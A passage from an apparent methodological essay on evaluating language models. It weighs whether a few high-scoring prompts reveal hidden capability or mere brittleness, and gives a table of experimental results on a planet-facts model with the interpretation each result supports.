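Even the figure meant to represent an expert does not reflect the four good prompts. A safety evaluator who reported that figure would understate by half what an attacker could obtain with time to search.

If the four prompts contain no facts about planets and still work on new and reversed questions, the ability is real by Harding and Sharadin's definition, though few users would see it. The two sides would agree on every score and still disagree about whether to call the model competent, so more data of the same kind won't settle this case.

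### Results and what they favour

The table applies to the planet model. In each row, the last column gives the doubt that the result would leave.

| Result | Reading it favours | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The gap disappears when a person marks the answers | Neither, since it was a scoring artefact | Whether the person marked correctly |
| The gap disappears on held-out questions | Neither, since it was luck | A small real gap may be left |
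| Identical runs differ as much as different prompts do | Neither, since chance explains the changes | Why the model is so uncertain |
| All numbered prompts succeed on the same questions, and lettered ones lower them all alike | Hidden capacity | The model may have memorised the questions in that layout |
| Each prompt succeeds on its own set of questions, run after run | Brittleness | The questions may be at the edge of the model's ability |
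| The winning prompt keeps its lead on new and reversed questions | Hidden capacity | Other changes to the task might still defeat it |
| The score falls far below 25% on reversed questions | Brittleness | The model may know the facts but misread the question |
| Only prompts that contain facts or a method reach 80% | Neither fully, since the prompt supplied part of the ability | The model may still need skill to use the help |
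| Four prompts in 100 reach 80% and pass every later test | Both: the ability is real, and few users will reach it | What "able" should mean |
| No prompt scores above 40% | Both: the model may lack the ability, or nobody has found the right prompt | How good the search was |
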